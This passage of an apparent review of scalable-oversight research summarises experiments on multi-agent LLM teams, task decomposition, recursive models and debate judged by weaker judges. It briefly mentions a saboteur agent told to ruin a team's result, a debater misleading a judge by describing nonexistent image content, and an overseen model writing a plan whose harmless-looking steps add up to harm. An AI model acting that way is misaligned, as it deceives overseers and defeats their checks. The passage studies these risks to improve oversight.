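Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each copy treats the others' answers as evidence and shifts towards the more common ones. The process resembles repeatedly drawing a ball at random from an urn with 60 white balls and 40 black ones, and returning it each time with another of the same colour. The share of white balls may drift up or down, but on average it stays at 60 percent. Similarly, discussion in the model changes individual answers but not the copies' average accuracy, which stayed roughly flat in the experiments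 too.

The final vote can still get worse. If five voters are each right 60 percent of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is right 68 percent of the time. If they talk until they all agree and their average accuracy doesn't change, the vote is right only 60 percent of the time.

This model leaves out the main reason to hold a discussion, because its copies only count answers and don't judge arguments. Choi and colleagues tested what better judgement could add by making each Qwen copy keep a right answer once it had given one. Average accuracy then rose to between 82 and 84 percent. Imposing that rule requires the answer key, but the result shows how much a team could gain by recognising right answers.

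Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out when a correct minority can win over an incorrect majority. In their model, an agent that disagrees with the majority goes along with it in public with probability c. It then adopts the majority's answer as its own with probability a. If it states its own answer instead, the visible disagreement can lead agents to reconsider. Let γ be the net rate at which reconsidering corrects answers. A small correct minority grows only if

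*(1 − c) × γ > c × a*

which means that c must be below γ/(γ + a). If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the minority dies out once agents hide their disagreement more than about 55 percent of the time.

The researchers measured these rates in nine language models by asking each agent for one answer to show the team and a private one. Teams gained less from discussion the further their rate of hidden disagreement rose above the threshold, and telling agents to answer honestly helped. Models that reason before answering hid their disagreement less often but adopted the majority's answer more readily. Turning their reasoning off increased the gain from discussion.

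But speaking up may not be enough, since forcing agents to state their own answers helped only one of four models, the older GPT-4o-mini. The agents could share only a recommendation and at most one clue per turn, so a correct agent had little chance to argue for its answer.

### Facts that only one model has

Those experiments used hidden profiles, tasks in which each team member holds a fact the others need. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduced HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks.

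In one task, four agents choose between taking shelter on a hill, in a town reached by a tunnel, or in a city reached by a bridge. They all know that the city's hotels have supplies, that the town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails up the hill. Each also knows one fact that the others don't:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
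- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A fire has blocked the truck.

Together these facts make both the bridge and the tunnel look unsafe, so the hill is the right choice.

Across 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time after discussion, while a single model with all the facts did so 80.7 percent of the time. The best team, made up of copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1 percent. Most teams did better than their members had before talking, so pooling facts helped somewhat, but using a single model is better when it can be given all the facts.

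The agents could reason well enough once they had the facts. On 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 teams were right 3.7 percent of the time in ordinary discussion and 92.6 percent when the researchers made each agent disclose everything at the start. A less drastic procedure raised accuracy to 80 percent. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong, and then the team decided.

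Telling one agent to disagree raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on three tasks from 23 to 49 percent but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89 to 31 percent. Larger teams gained less from discussion, which added 35 points for teams of three and less than one point for teams of seven. However, each team size had different tasks, and most sizes had only five.

People have the same trouble. On three tasks, Li and colleagues found that discussion raised human accuracy from 12.5 to 38.5 percent, compared with 60.4 percent for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8 to 23.3 percent, compared with 73.3 percent when it had all the facts. Discussion closed a little over half of the gap between accuracy before discussion and accuracy with all the facts for people, and a little under a third for GPT-4.1.

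### When a team knows who the expert is

A team may also fail to use knowledge that is openly available to it. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested teams of four models that first answered alone, then talked for four rounds and finally voted. Two of the tasks were survival exercises that involved ranking 15 items, one after a crash on the moon and the other after a yacht fire at sea. The third was the hidden-profile task about candidates for student president.

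For these tasks, the researchers used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. They made one agent the expert by giving it the official reasons behind the correct ranking. In some runs they told the team who the expert was and instructed the others to start from the expert's full ranking, change it only for a clear reason, and avoid compromise. The table shows how many places the rankings were off in total, so lower is better.

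| Task | Expert alone | Team told who the expert is | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 15.0 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at sea | 21.4 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Teams of four experts did about as well as one expert, so conversation alone did not make the rankings worse. The rankings got worse when teams mixed an expert with non-experts. Telling the team who the expert was made almost no difference on the two survival exercises.

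The transcripts show that teams fell behind their expert because members compromised with it instead of deferring to it. In one discussion of the moon exercise, the expert refused to move the heating unit up the list, because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their suits controlled temperature. Another agent praised these points but proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams whose members made more such compromises fell further behind the expert on the moon and student president tasks, and teams that deferred more did better. The pattern on the yacht task was similar but not statistically significant.

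Teams also fell further behind the expert as they grew from two to four to eight agents, because they had more non-expert views to average in. An automated search for better instructions reduced the error on the moon exercise from 23.2 to 16.8, but under the new instructions agents had to copy the expert exactly, which removes the point of a discussion.

The same habit seemed to protect teams from a saboteur. When one agent received the worst possible ranking and instructions to ruin the result, the team's ranking got only slightly worse. This is an advantage for oversight if one judge may be compromised. However, a team can't easily resist a lone saboteur and still follow a lone expert, because the two can look much alike to the other members when both hold a view far from everyone else's and refuse to give it up.

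Pappu and colleagues then tested stronger and more varied models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. They report that teams fell 6.3 to 41.1 percent short of their experts. The "expert" in these figures is an ideal selector that picks a correct member whenever there is one, the selection ceiling from the section on mathematics. The table adds more ordinary comparisons.

| Benchmark | Vote, no discussion | Ordinary team | Best single model | Team told the expert | Ideal selector |
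|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 83% | 86% | 86.5% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73% | 76% | 78% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 44% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 14% | 28% | 29% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 61% | 63% | 73.5% | 75% | 79.0% |

The ordinary team scored only 0.5 to 10.5 points below the best single model. With 100 questions per benchmark, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Teams told which model was the expert beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, which meets the usual definition of strong synergy.

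The researchers told teams which member was the expert on each question, and they used the answer key to choose a model that had been right if there was one. That help would not be available in practice. Even with it, teams scored only 36 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, although at least one model was right on 47.5 percent of the questions.

These teams also gained more from discussion than Choi's did, probably because Choi mostly used copies of one model, so no member was much better than the rest. Discussion beat a plain vote on all five benchmarks, by 2 to 14 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 scored 29 percent alone, and its three teammates scored between 12.5 and 15 percent. They could outvote GPT-5 before the discussion, but afterwards the team did almost as well as GPT-5 alone. Discussion can undo much of the damage that weak voters cause, though it worked poorly in mathematics,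 where two of the four models scored below 40 percent.

### Which failures people share

Pappu and colleagues contrast their teams with human groups, which in older experiments did as well as their expert once they knew who it was. Their study did not test people, and human groups don't always use expertise well. Bahrami's pairs gave too much weight to the partner with poor eyesight, and the Romanian students' groups ranked survival items no better than their average member. But those people had to work out for themselves who was better. The models kept averaging even after being told who the expert was and being told not to compromise, which seems particular to them.

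Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable causes this, but they have not tested the idea, for example by comparing models before and after that training. The models in the survival exercises were also small and are now old, so newer ones may defer more readily. Current models vary widely in how well they work with others. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) scored 19 of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Models with downloadable weights generally scored lower than closed models, but the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, outscored five closed models.

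### When dividing the work pays

In all these experiments, every member worked on the same question. Teams can also split up a longer job, and Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested when that helps. The researchers, from Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents, whose results the system simply joined together.
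- Agents working under a coordinator.
- Agents discussing the task as peers.
- A hybrid, with a coordinator and some discussion between peers.

They ran 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, and gave single agents and teams the same total computing. The last two columns of the table compare the worst and best kinds of team with the single agent, as a percentage of the single agent's score.

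| Task | Single agent's score | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |

Across all the results, teams did 0.3 percent worse on average than single agents. They did much better on some tasks and much worse on others, and records of two runs show how this happened.

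One Minecraft task was to make a stone wall. The single agent did this in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and making the wall. The team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Looking up a recipe is instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful. Their messages to each other used up computing that the team needed for planning.

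In a financial task about a merger, the single agent searched the news, then company filings, and continued one item at a time without investigating broadly enough. In the team, one agent covered news and regulation, another read the filings, and a third studied the effect on operations. None of the three had to wait for another's result, and a coordinator combined their findings. In Steiner's terms, this task was divisible, whereas each step of the Minecraft task depended on the one before.

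Kim and colleagues also estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 percent of the time. This makes sense, since a good agent leaves less to improve and coordination still adds overhead. The rule fitted 94 percent of the cases on the bug-fixing and command-line tasks, but it is rough. The best team gained a little on office tasks, where single agents scored 62.9 percent, and almost nothing on command-line tasks, where single agents scored 34.4 percent. The term for this effect in their formula also loses statistical significance once the analysis allows for correlation between results on the same benchmark.

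The full formula explains about 37 percent of the variation in results it was not fitted to. A simpler formula that uses only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36 percent, so detailed measurements of how the agents coordinated added very little. The full formula correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87 percent of held-out cases. But in tests of three newer models on the web task, it predicted every time that the hybrid team would do best, and another kind of team always did better.

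The study also found that independent agents amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about four-fold for agents under a coordinator. These figures measure extra work that the researchers traced to coordination failures. By their other measure, the share of tasks that failed, errors rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Error amplification also had no significant effect on performance once they controlled for other factors.

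Results from the three newer models did suggest that weaker agents gain more from teamwork. On the web task, GPT-5.2 scored 45 percent alone and 48 percent with its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Flash went from 34 to 48 percent. Each team score is the highest among four kinds of team, chosen after seeing the results, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated.

### Weaker teams against a stronger model

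Adding weaker members to a strong team can lower its score. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams that mixed two small models did worse than a team of only the better model in six of eight comparisons. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, the mixed team scored 33.7 percent and the all-Qwen team 58.8. Kim and colleagues found that mixed teams under a coordinator averaged 12.6 points below teams of only the stronger model. Mixed teams did not show this loss when their members conferred as peers. One GPT-5 working with two copies of the much weaker GPT-5 nano scored 51 percent on the web task, about the same as three copies of GPT-5.

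The results may depend on what the members exchange. In *AgentFugue* (2026), four different models worked on long search tasks and shared notes through a common hub. The weaker models gained more than ten points, and even the strongest, Kimi K2.5, did a few points better than it had alone. An agent's notes on what it found on a web page are easier to check and reuse than its opinion about the final answer.

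Those teams all included the strong model they were compared with. For oversight, the harder test is to outperform a strong model outside the team, and weaker teams have sometimes done so. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Liang and colleagues in which two copies of GPT-3.5 argued opposite sides while a third agent guided them to an answer. On one difficult benchmark, this team outperformed GPT-4 working without such a discussion.

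The team in that experiment made several model calls per question, and the extra computing may explain many such results. A team with a planner, a worker and a critic typically uses two or three times as many calls as a single agent. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) gave both the same number of calls and found no advantage for the team. An overseer with access only to weaker models may care more about cost than the number of calls, since weaker models are usually much cheaper.

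*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compared weak teams with a strong model at equal cost. A team of ten copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, cost about as much to run as one or two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. The researchers ran several teams separately and kept the best result. For the price of five GPT-5.6-sol agents, the Qwen teams did better on four of eight tasks. One task was to formalise Carleson's theorem, a result in mathematical analysis. On that task, a single GPT-5.6-sol agent beat a single Qwen team, but the best of eight Qwen teams scored 52.0, compared with 47.9 for the best of five GPT-5.6-sol agents.

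The weaker teams won partly because their results varied more. Suppose a strong agent's scores average 46 with a standard deviation of 2, and a weak team's average 40 with a standard deviation of 8. If both follow a bell curve, the best of five strong runs will average about 48 and the best of eight weak runs about 51. This advantage depends on a reliable way to score the results. Without one, someone has to choose among eight attempts that are mostly worse than the strong agent's, and the wide spread means a bad choice can score much lower.

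## Experiments that divide a problem among weaker workers

Most of the model teams in the previous section worked on one question together, whereas amplification divides a question among workers who each see only a small part. Researchers have tried this with programmers, and with language models on books, puzzles and very long documents. How strongly a success supports amplification depends on who worked out how to divide the task, whether anyone could check the parts, and whether a stronger reasoner could have done as well alone with the same resources.

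### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought, the research organisation behind *Factored Cognition*, had people write programs in relay. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require both some insight and a working program. One is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Ought estimated that one player alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Each player in the relay worked for ten minutes, then left the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had seen none of it.

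The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem. Even at 90 minutes per problem, people working alone would have solved 32 in that time. This comparison is rough, because nobody timed people working alone and 15 of the problems had five players or fewer. One of the failed answers was also off by only about a hundred-millionth.

One participant recalled opening ten pages of notes on everything earlier players had tried, with no clear next step. Reading the problem and the notes sometimes took the whole turn. The participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a specific task. For one problem about primes, the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a newcomer could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

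The longest relay had 41 players and lasted nearly seven hours. One wrong line of code remained at the end, because finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the program. The website could check a final answer, but nothing checked the parts of the solution before then.

The players had to divide each problem themselves, with little practice. Ought drew few conclusions, since the choice of problems, the players or the software could each have caused the failures. The relay was also a loose test of amplification, because the players took turns working on the same document instead of answering separate questions. In a tree of workers, most people would have no history to read, but someone would still have to write questions that make sense on their own, which the relay players often failed to do for each other.

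### Training a model on divided questions

In the same year, Christiano and colleagues tested whether a model could learn from divided questions when the way to divide them was already known. They used five small computing tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network. A short program split the questions in place of a person.

One of the tasks resembles following a card through repeated shuffles. Suppose a fixed shuffle rearranges 64 cards, and the question is where card 5 ends up after 40 shuffles. The program first asks the model where card 5 is after 20 shuffles. If the answer is position 31, the program asks where a card in position 31 goes after another 20. The model then trains on the combined answer. At first it can learn only the easiest cases, which the program can answer without the model's help. Once the model has learned those, the program can use its answers to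 solve slightly harder cases.

The model trained by amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained directly on the right answers, though it needed about twice as much computing per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 outside demonstrations of how to split a question, while direct training needed tens of millions of right answers.

Repeated small gains can therefore add up, at least when every split is correct and the system can look up basic facts reliably. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can divide interesting real-world tasks. They also compared the model only with a similar model that had the answers, not with a stronger reasoner.

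### Summaries of summaries

Three years later, OpenAI tried the messier task of summarising whole novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to do this, although the model could read only about 1,500 words at a time. A fixed rule cut each book into sections. The model summarised the sections, then groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. People wrote and compared summaries at each level to train the model.

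This made supervision much cheaper, since having people read whole books to write or judge each summary would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. A reader could also trace a doubtful statement in the final summary back through the lower-level summaries to the original passage.

The researchers tested the system on the 40 most popular books of 2020. Two people read and summarised each book, then rated the summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5 percent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15 percent scored 5, but on average they scored well below the human ones.

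The final summaries also scored well below the model's summaries of individual parts, because mistakes from every level ended up in them. Raters had judged each partial summary only against the text the model was given, so it could score well even if a lower-level summary had already left out something important.

Some errors came from reading a passage out of context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, as the chapter makes clear. The model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Other summaries read like lists of events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir, from a model trained only to imitate human examples, mentioned a woman named Laura with breast cancer but not that Obama won the election.

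Wu and colleagues point to a harder problem that better section summaries might not solve. A novel can build up love or resentment through dozens of small details, none important enough to include in a summary of its chapter. An overseer looking for a slow pattern of deception in a long record would face the same difficulty.

### A million moves without a mistake

The strongest result in favour of dividing a task comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with an exact procedure. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare, and can move only one disk at a time and never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone usually managed five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves, and failed soon after that.

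Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the 20-disk puzzle using GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap model. Their system, MAKER, started a fresh copy of the model for every move. Each copy received the rules, the position of the disks and the previous move, and returned its move and the new position. The system kept requesting the same move until one answer had three more votes than any other. A 3–0 vote settled the move, but 3–1 required at least one more vote.

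If each vote is right with probability p, and the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

*1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)<sup>k</sup>)*

This assumes that errors are independent and, as the worst case, that all wrong votes go to the same answer. If one vote in 1,000 is wrong, using a single vote per move would produce about 1,000 errors in a million moves. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance of a perfect run to about 99.9 percent. The table shows the lead needed for a 95 percent chance of a perfect run.

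| Wrong votes | 1,000 moves | 1 million moves | 1 billion moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 in 10 | 5 | 8 | 11 |

With accurate workers, the average number of votes per move is close to the required lead. The lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the total number of votes for s moves grows as s × ln s. In the first row, a task with a thousand times as many moves needs only about one more vote per move.

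Voting after every move is essential to keeping the cost down. If one vote in 100 is wrong, having each worker make 100 moves before a vote roughly doubles the total cost. With 1,000 moves per worker, the cost rises more than 10,000-fold, because a worker hardly ever makes 1,000 moves without a mistake.

In practice, the copies' errors weren't fully independent. One move took 18 votes to settle because the model kept reading the disks on one peg in the wrong order. If that mistake had been more common than the right answer, adding votes would have made the wrong answer more likely to win, as with the trap questions in the section on mathematics. The system reduced such errors by discarding answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, since these often came from copies whose reasoning had gone wrong.

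### How much the known procedure helped

Every copy of the model also received a strategy for the whole puzzle. If the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, the next move was to shift that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was the only legal move of a different disk. A programmer could use these two rules to solve the puzzle in a few lines of code, so the models' achievement was to follow them a million times without an error.

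Meyerson and colleagues wanted to test exactly that, separately from finding a strategy. They note that models usually suggest this strategy when they aren't given one, so a model could have supplied the decomposition here. But the Towers of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise. A model asked to judge an unfamiliar security design is unlikely to find two rules that break the job into a million easy steps.

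In a smaller experiment, MAKER's models did choose how to divide the work. Some copies of GPT-4.1-mini proposed ways to split a multiplication into smaller problems, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated the process on the smaller problems. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95 percent of those with two six-digit numbers, outperforming a single copy working alone. This is evidence that weak models can find a decomposition, though textbooks already explain how to split a multiplication.

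A program could easily check whether a move follows the two rules, but MAKER relied on votes. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes this voting as repeated random sampling rather than a fixed logical check. This is encouraging for an overseer because voting can work without an outside checker, but it still requires the right answer to be the most common one at every step.

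The small model cost much less. The researchers estimated that the more expensive reasoning models they considered would have cost more even without errors, because each of a million moves needed at least one call. But this comparison assumes that every model makes one move at a time. A stronger model allowed to write code could have solved the whole puzzle for almost nothing.

Meyerson and colleagues also see a safety benefit. A worker who sees only one small step has little opportunity to do harm or collude with others, and people can inspect each step separately. But if the model being overseen wrote the plan, the plan could be harmful even when each step looks harmless.

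### Models that call themselves

In a recursive language model, the model itself decides how to divide the task. Prime Intellect, an AI company, traces the method to an October 2025 blog post by Alex Zhang. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes it in full. The model works in a programming environment that stores a long document, rather than reading the document directly. It writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and send questions about the pieces to other copies of itself or to a cheaper model. More code then combines the answers.

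In the main experiments, GPT-5 planned the work and the weaker GPT-5-mini answered questions about the pieces. The table gives scores out of 100. In its third column, GPT-5 could search the stored text with code but couldn't call a helper.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | With code, no helpers | With code and helpers | Cost per question, alone → with helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a large program | 24 | 58 | 62 | $0.13 → $0.11 |
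| Combining facts from 1,000 documents | 0 | 88 | 91.3 | Not available → $0.99 |
| Labelling and counting entries | 44 | 36 | 56 | $0.14 → $0.43 |
| Finding pairs of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58 | $0.16 → $0.33 |

On the first two tasks, most of the gain came from storing the text outside the model. The 1,000 documents contained at least 6 million tokens, and GPT-5 could take in only 272,000 at once, so it needed a method like this. An ordinary coding agent that kept the text in a file did about as well as the recursive system on the first three tasks.

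Helpers made more of a difference on the last two tasks, where almost every entry mattered. A program can't easily classify the question in each entry by keywords, but a helper can do so by reading it. The code can then count the labels or compare the pairs. These tasks suit amplification well because they divide into many small judgements, and combining those judgements takes only arithmetic.

The stronger model divided the problem and the weaker one worked on the pieces, as in Anthropic's research system. In amplification, the overseer divides the problem, even though the overseer may be the weakest reasoner involved.

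Weaker models have also used the method to beat stronger ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini calling itself outperformed plain GPT-5 on difficult long documents and cost less per question. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the open model Qwen3-Coder scored 36 alone on the labelling task and 48 when it called itself, compared with 44 for GPT-5 alone. But Qwen3-Coder calling itself cost more than four times as much as GPT-5 alone, and its lead was only about two questions out of 50. GPT-5 regained the lead, with a score of 56, when it could use the same method with helpers.

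Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, came close to plain GPT-5 on three long-document tasks after training on 1,000 records of the much larger Qwen3-Coder doing such work. The small model therefore learned from a stronger one how to divide problems.

### When more division makes things worse

Helpers that can call their own helpers can split a problem further. GPT-5's score on finding pairs rose from 58 with one level of helpers to 76 with three, while Qwen3-Coder's score on labelling fell from 48 to 32. Qwen3-Coder often made mistakes in its code, and with more levels the helpers made them too.

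*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that, with such levels, separate workers with small memories can in principle solve problems that would require a single worker to have an exponentially larger memory. The Towers of Hanoi shows why. To move 20 disks, a solver moves the top 19 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the 19 back on top. Each move of 19 disks splits in the same way. The solution takes over a million moves, but the solver needs to keep track of only about 20 unfinished jobs at a time. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that work this way, solving each subproblem separately and returning only its answer. The first paper's proof doesn't guarantee that a trained model will find a good split or carry it out correctly.

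Two attempts to reproduce the results found smaller benefits from calling helpers. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) reports that helpers improved Qwen3-Coder's scores on three tasks but lowered GPT-5's on two of the three. On the program-understanding task, GPT-5 scored 65.2 without helpers and 59.5 with them, a difference of about three answers out of 50. On the labelling task, GPT-5 without helpers scored 50.5 in this study and 36 in the original experiments, so small differences in either study are weak evidence.

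Alizadeh and colleagues got larger gains by having the model try eight ways of working through the text. They kept the attempts that agreed on the most common answer, then chose among those by length and the model's stated confidence. This raised GPT-5's score on the program task to 74.1 without any helpers. On documents short enough to read at once, the model often did worse when it called helpers than when it read the document directly.

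Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested two newer open models on 20 questions per task. On the labelling task, Kimi K2 scored 86.6 alone, 60 with one level of helpers and 55 with two. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0 alone to 42.1 with one level, but Wang found that when working alone it had worked out answers and lost the points by writing long explanations instead of using the required format.

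Dividing simple work also led to a failure seen in the relay game. When DeepSeek with two levels of helpers was asked to find some "magic numbers" hidden in a long text, it once lost track of the text and replied with the magic numbers of nuclear physics, a real but unrelated set. DeepSeek alone answered all 20 such questions correctly, averaging 3.6 seconds each, while the two-level version got 70 percent right and took nearly six minutes per question.

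### Hints about how to divide a problem

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much it helps to tell a model how to divide the work. They tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems whose parts depend on one another. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Calling itself | Calling itself, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
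| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| All | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

The recursive version did better than the model alone in every subject when it had hints, but it did much worse in mathematics and computer science without them. The large gains in logic and chess may come as much from running code as from dividing the problem, since a program can search through chess moves or test logical conditions.

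The researchers could write useful hints because they knew how the problems were built. An overseer can also write them for a familiar kind of audit. For a problem that only the stronger model understands, the hints would have to come from that model, and the overseer would need a way to check whether the model's proposed division of the problem leaves anything out.

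## Experiments with debates judged by weaker judges

In debate, the debaters work out how to divide the problem, whereas in amplification the overseer must do so. Experimenters test debate with a judge who has some handicap, such as not having read the story that a question is about or being worse at mathematics than the debaters. They usually assign one debater to argue for the right answer and the other for a wrong one.

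Suppose a judge is right 60 percent of the time alone and 80 percent of the time after a debate. The debate seems to have helped, but any advice might have helped as much. Many experiments therefore include a control called consultancy, in which a single adviser often has to argue for a wrong answer.

Papers often omit a comparison with the strong model's own accuracy. If a judge is right 60 percent of the time alone and 80 percent after a debate, and the model is right 95 percent of the time when it answers directly, the debate has closed 20 of the 35 points between them. Anyone who could trust the model would do better to take its answer. Overseers use debate because they can't assume the model is trustworthy, so the improvement may still be useful even though the judge remains 15 points less accurate than the model.

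### Stories the judge hasn't read

The first experiments found that debate didn't help judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a long text to write the most convincing case they could for a right answer and for a wrong one. People who hadn't read the whole text then chose between the answers. Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* added a round of counter-arguments, and judges again did about as well without any arguments as with them.

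*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had a better result with human debaters who could see a story hidden from the judge. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy. Longer exchanges and stronger debaters may explain the improvement. The study found no such benefit when GPT-4 debated.

Language models soon became good enough at debating. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also used hidden passages and involved over a thousand hours of human judging. The researchers had the models produce several arguments and kept the most persuasive, rather than training the debaters. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. The table gives the results for the most persuasive debaters.

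| Judge | Alone | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The models scored low after consultancy partly because the judge was gullible. Julian Michael, who worked on the 2023 study, said in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90 percent of the time. If a consultant argues for the right answer half the time, a judge who always agrees with the consultant will be right half the time. Debate protects such a judge to some extent, because the judge can't believe both sides.

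Hidden passages also suit debate unusually well because debaters could quote short extracts that the judge could trust to be genuine. If debaters disagree about why a character left home, one sentence from the story may settle it for any reader. In Laughlin and Ellis's terms, the judge can recognise the right answer on seeing it.

That advantage disappears if the judge can't trust the evidence. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) used debates about pictures with a judge who couldn't see them. Unlike a verified quotation, which is part of the text itself, a debater's description of a picture is only another claim. The paper warns that an eloquent model can mislead such a judge by describing things that aren't there.

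### When the judge can see everything

An overseer of a very capable model will often have all the relevant documents and still not understand them. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a 2024 study from Google DeepMind, therefore extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side to argue. But debate clearly beat the judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, and results on the other tasks were mixed.

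This pattern makes sense, because a gap in skill is harder to close with a quotation. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a step in a proof is valid. Both can point to the same line, and a judge who doesn't know the relevant theorem still won't be able to tell who is right. In theory, the debaters could keep dividing the dispute into smaller parts until the judge could settle it, but a few short speeches leave little room for that.

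Assigning one debater the right answer also makes the judge's job easier than it would be in practice, where both debaters may be wrong. Elasky and Nakasako let debaters choose their own positions in coding and reasoning experiments published in February 2026. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Showing the judge only the debaters' answers, without any arguments, worked at least as well as either method. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse whichever plausible argument they had read, and debate made this worse.

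In May the same two researchers and a colleague reported better results with a simpler format. One model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. Neither had special training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared this with having only the proposer speak. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from coloured grids.

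| Debaters and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Judge's gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

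The points in the last column come from a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The gains in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. In the third row, the gain depended on how the researchers worded the judge's instructions.

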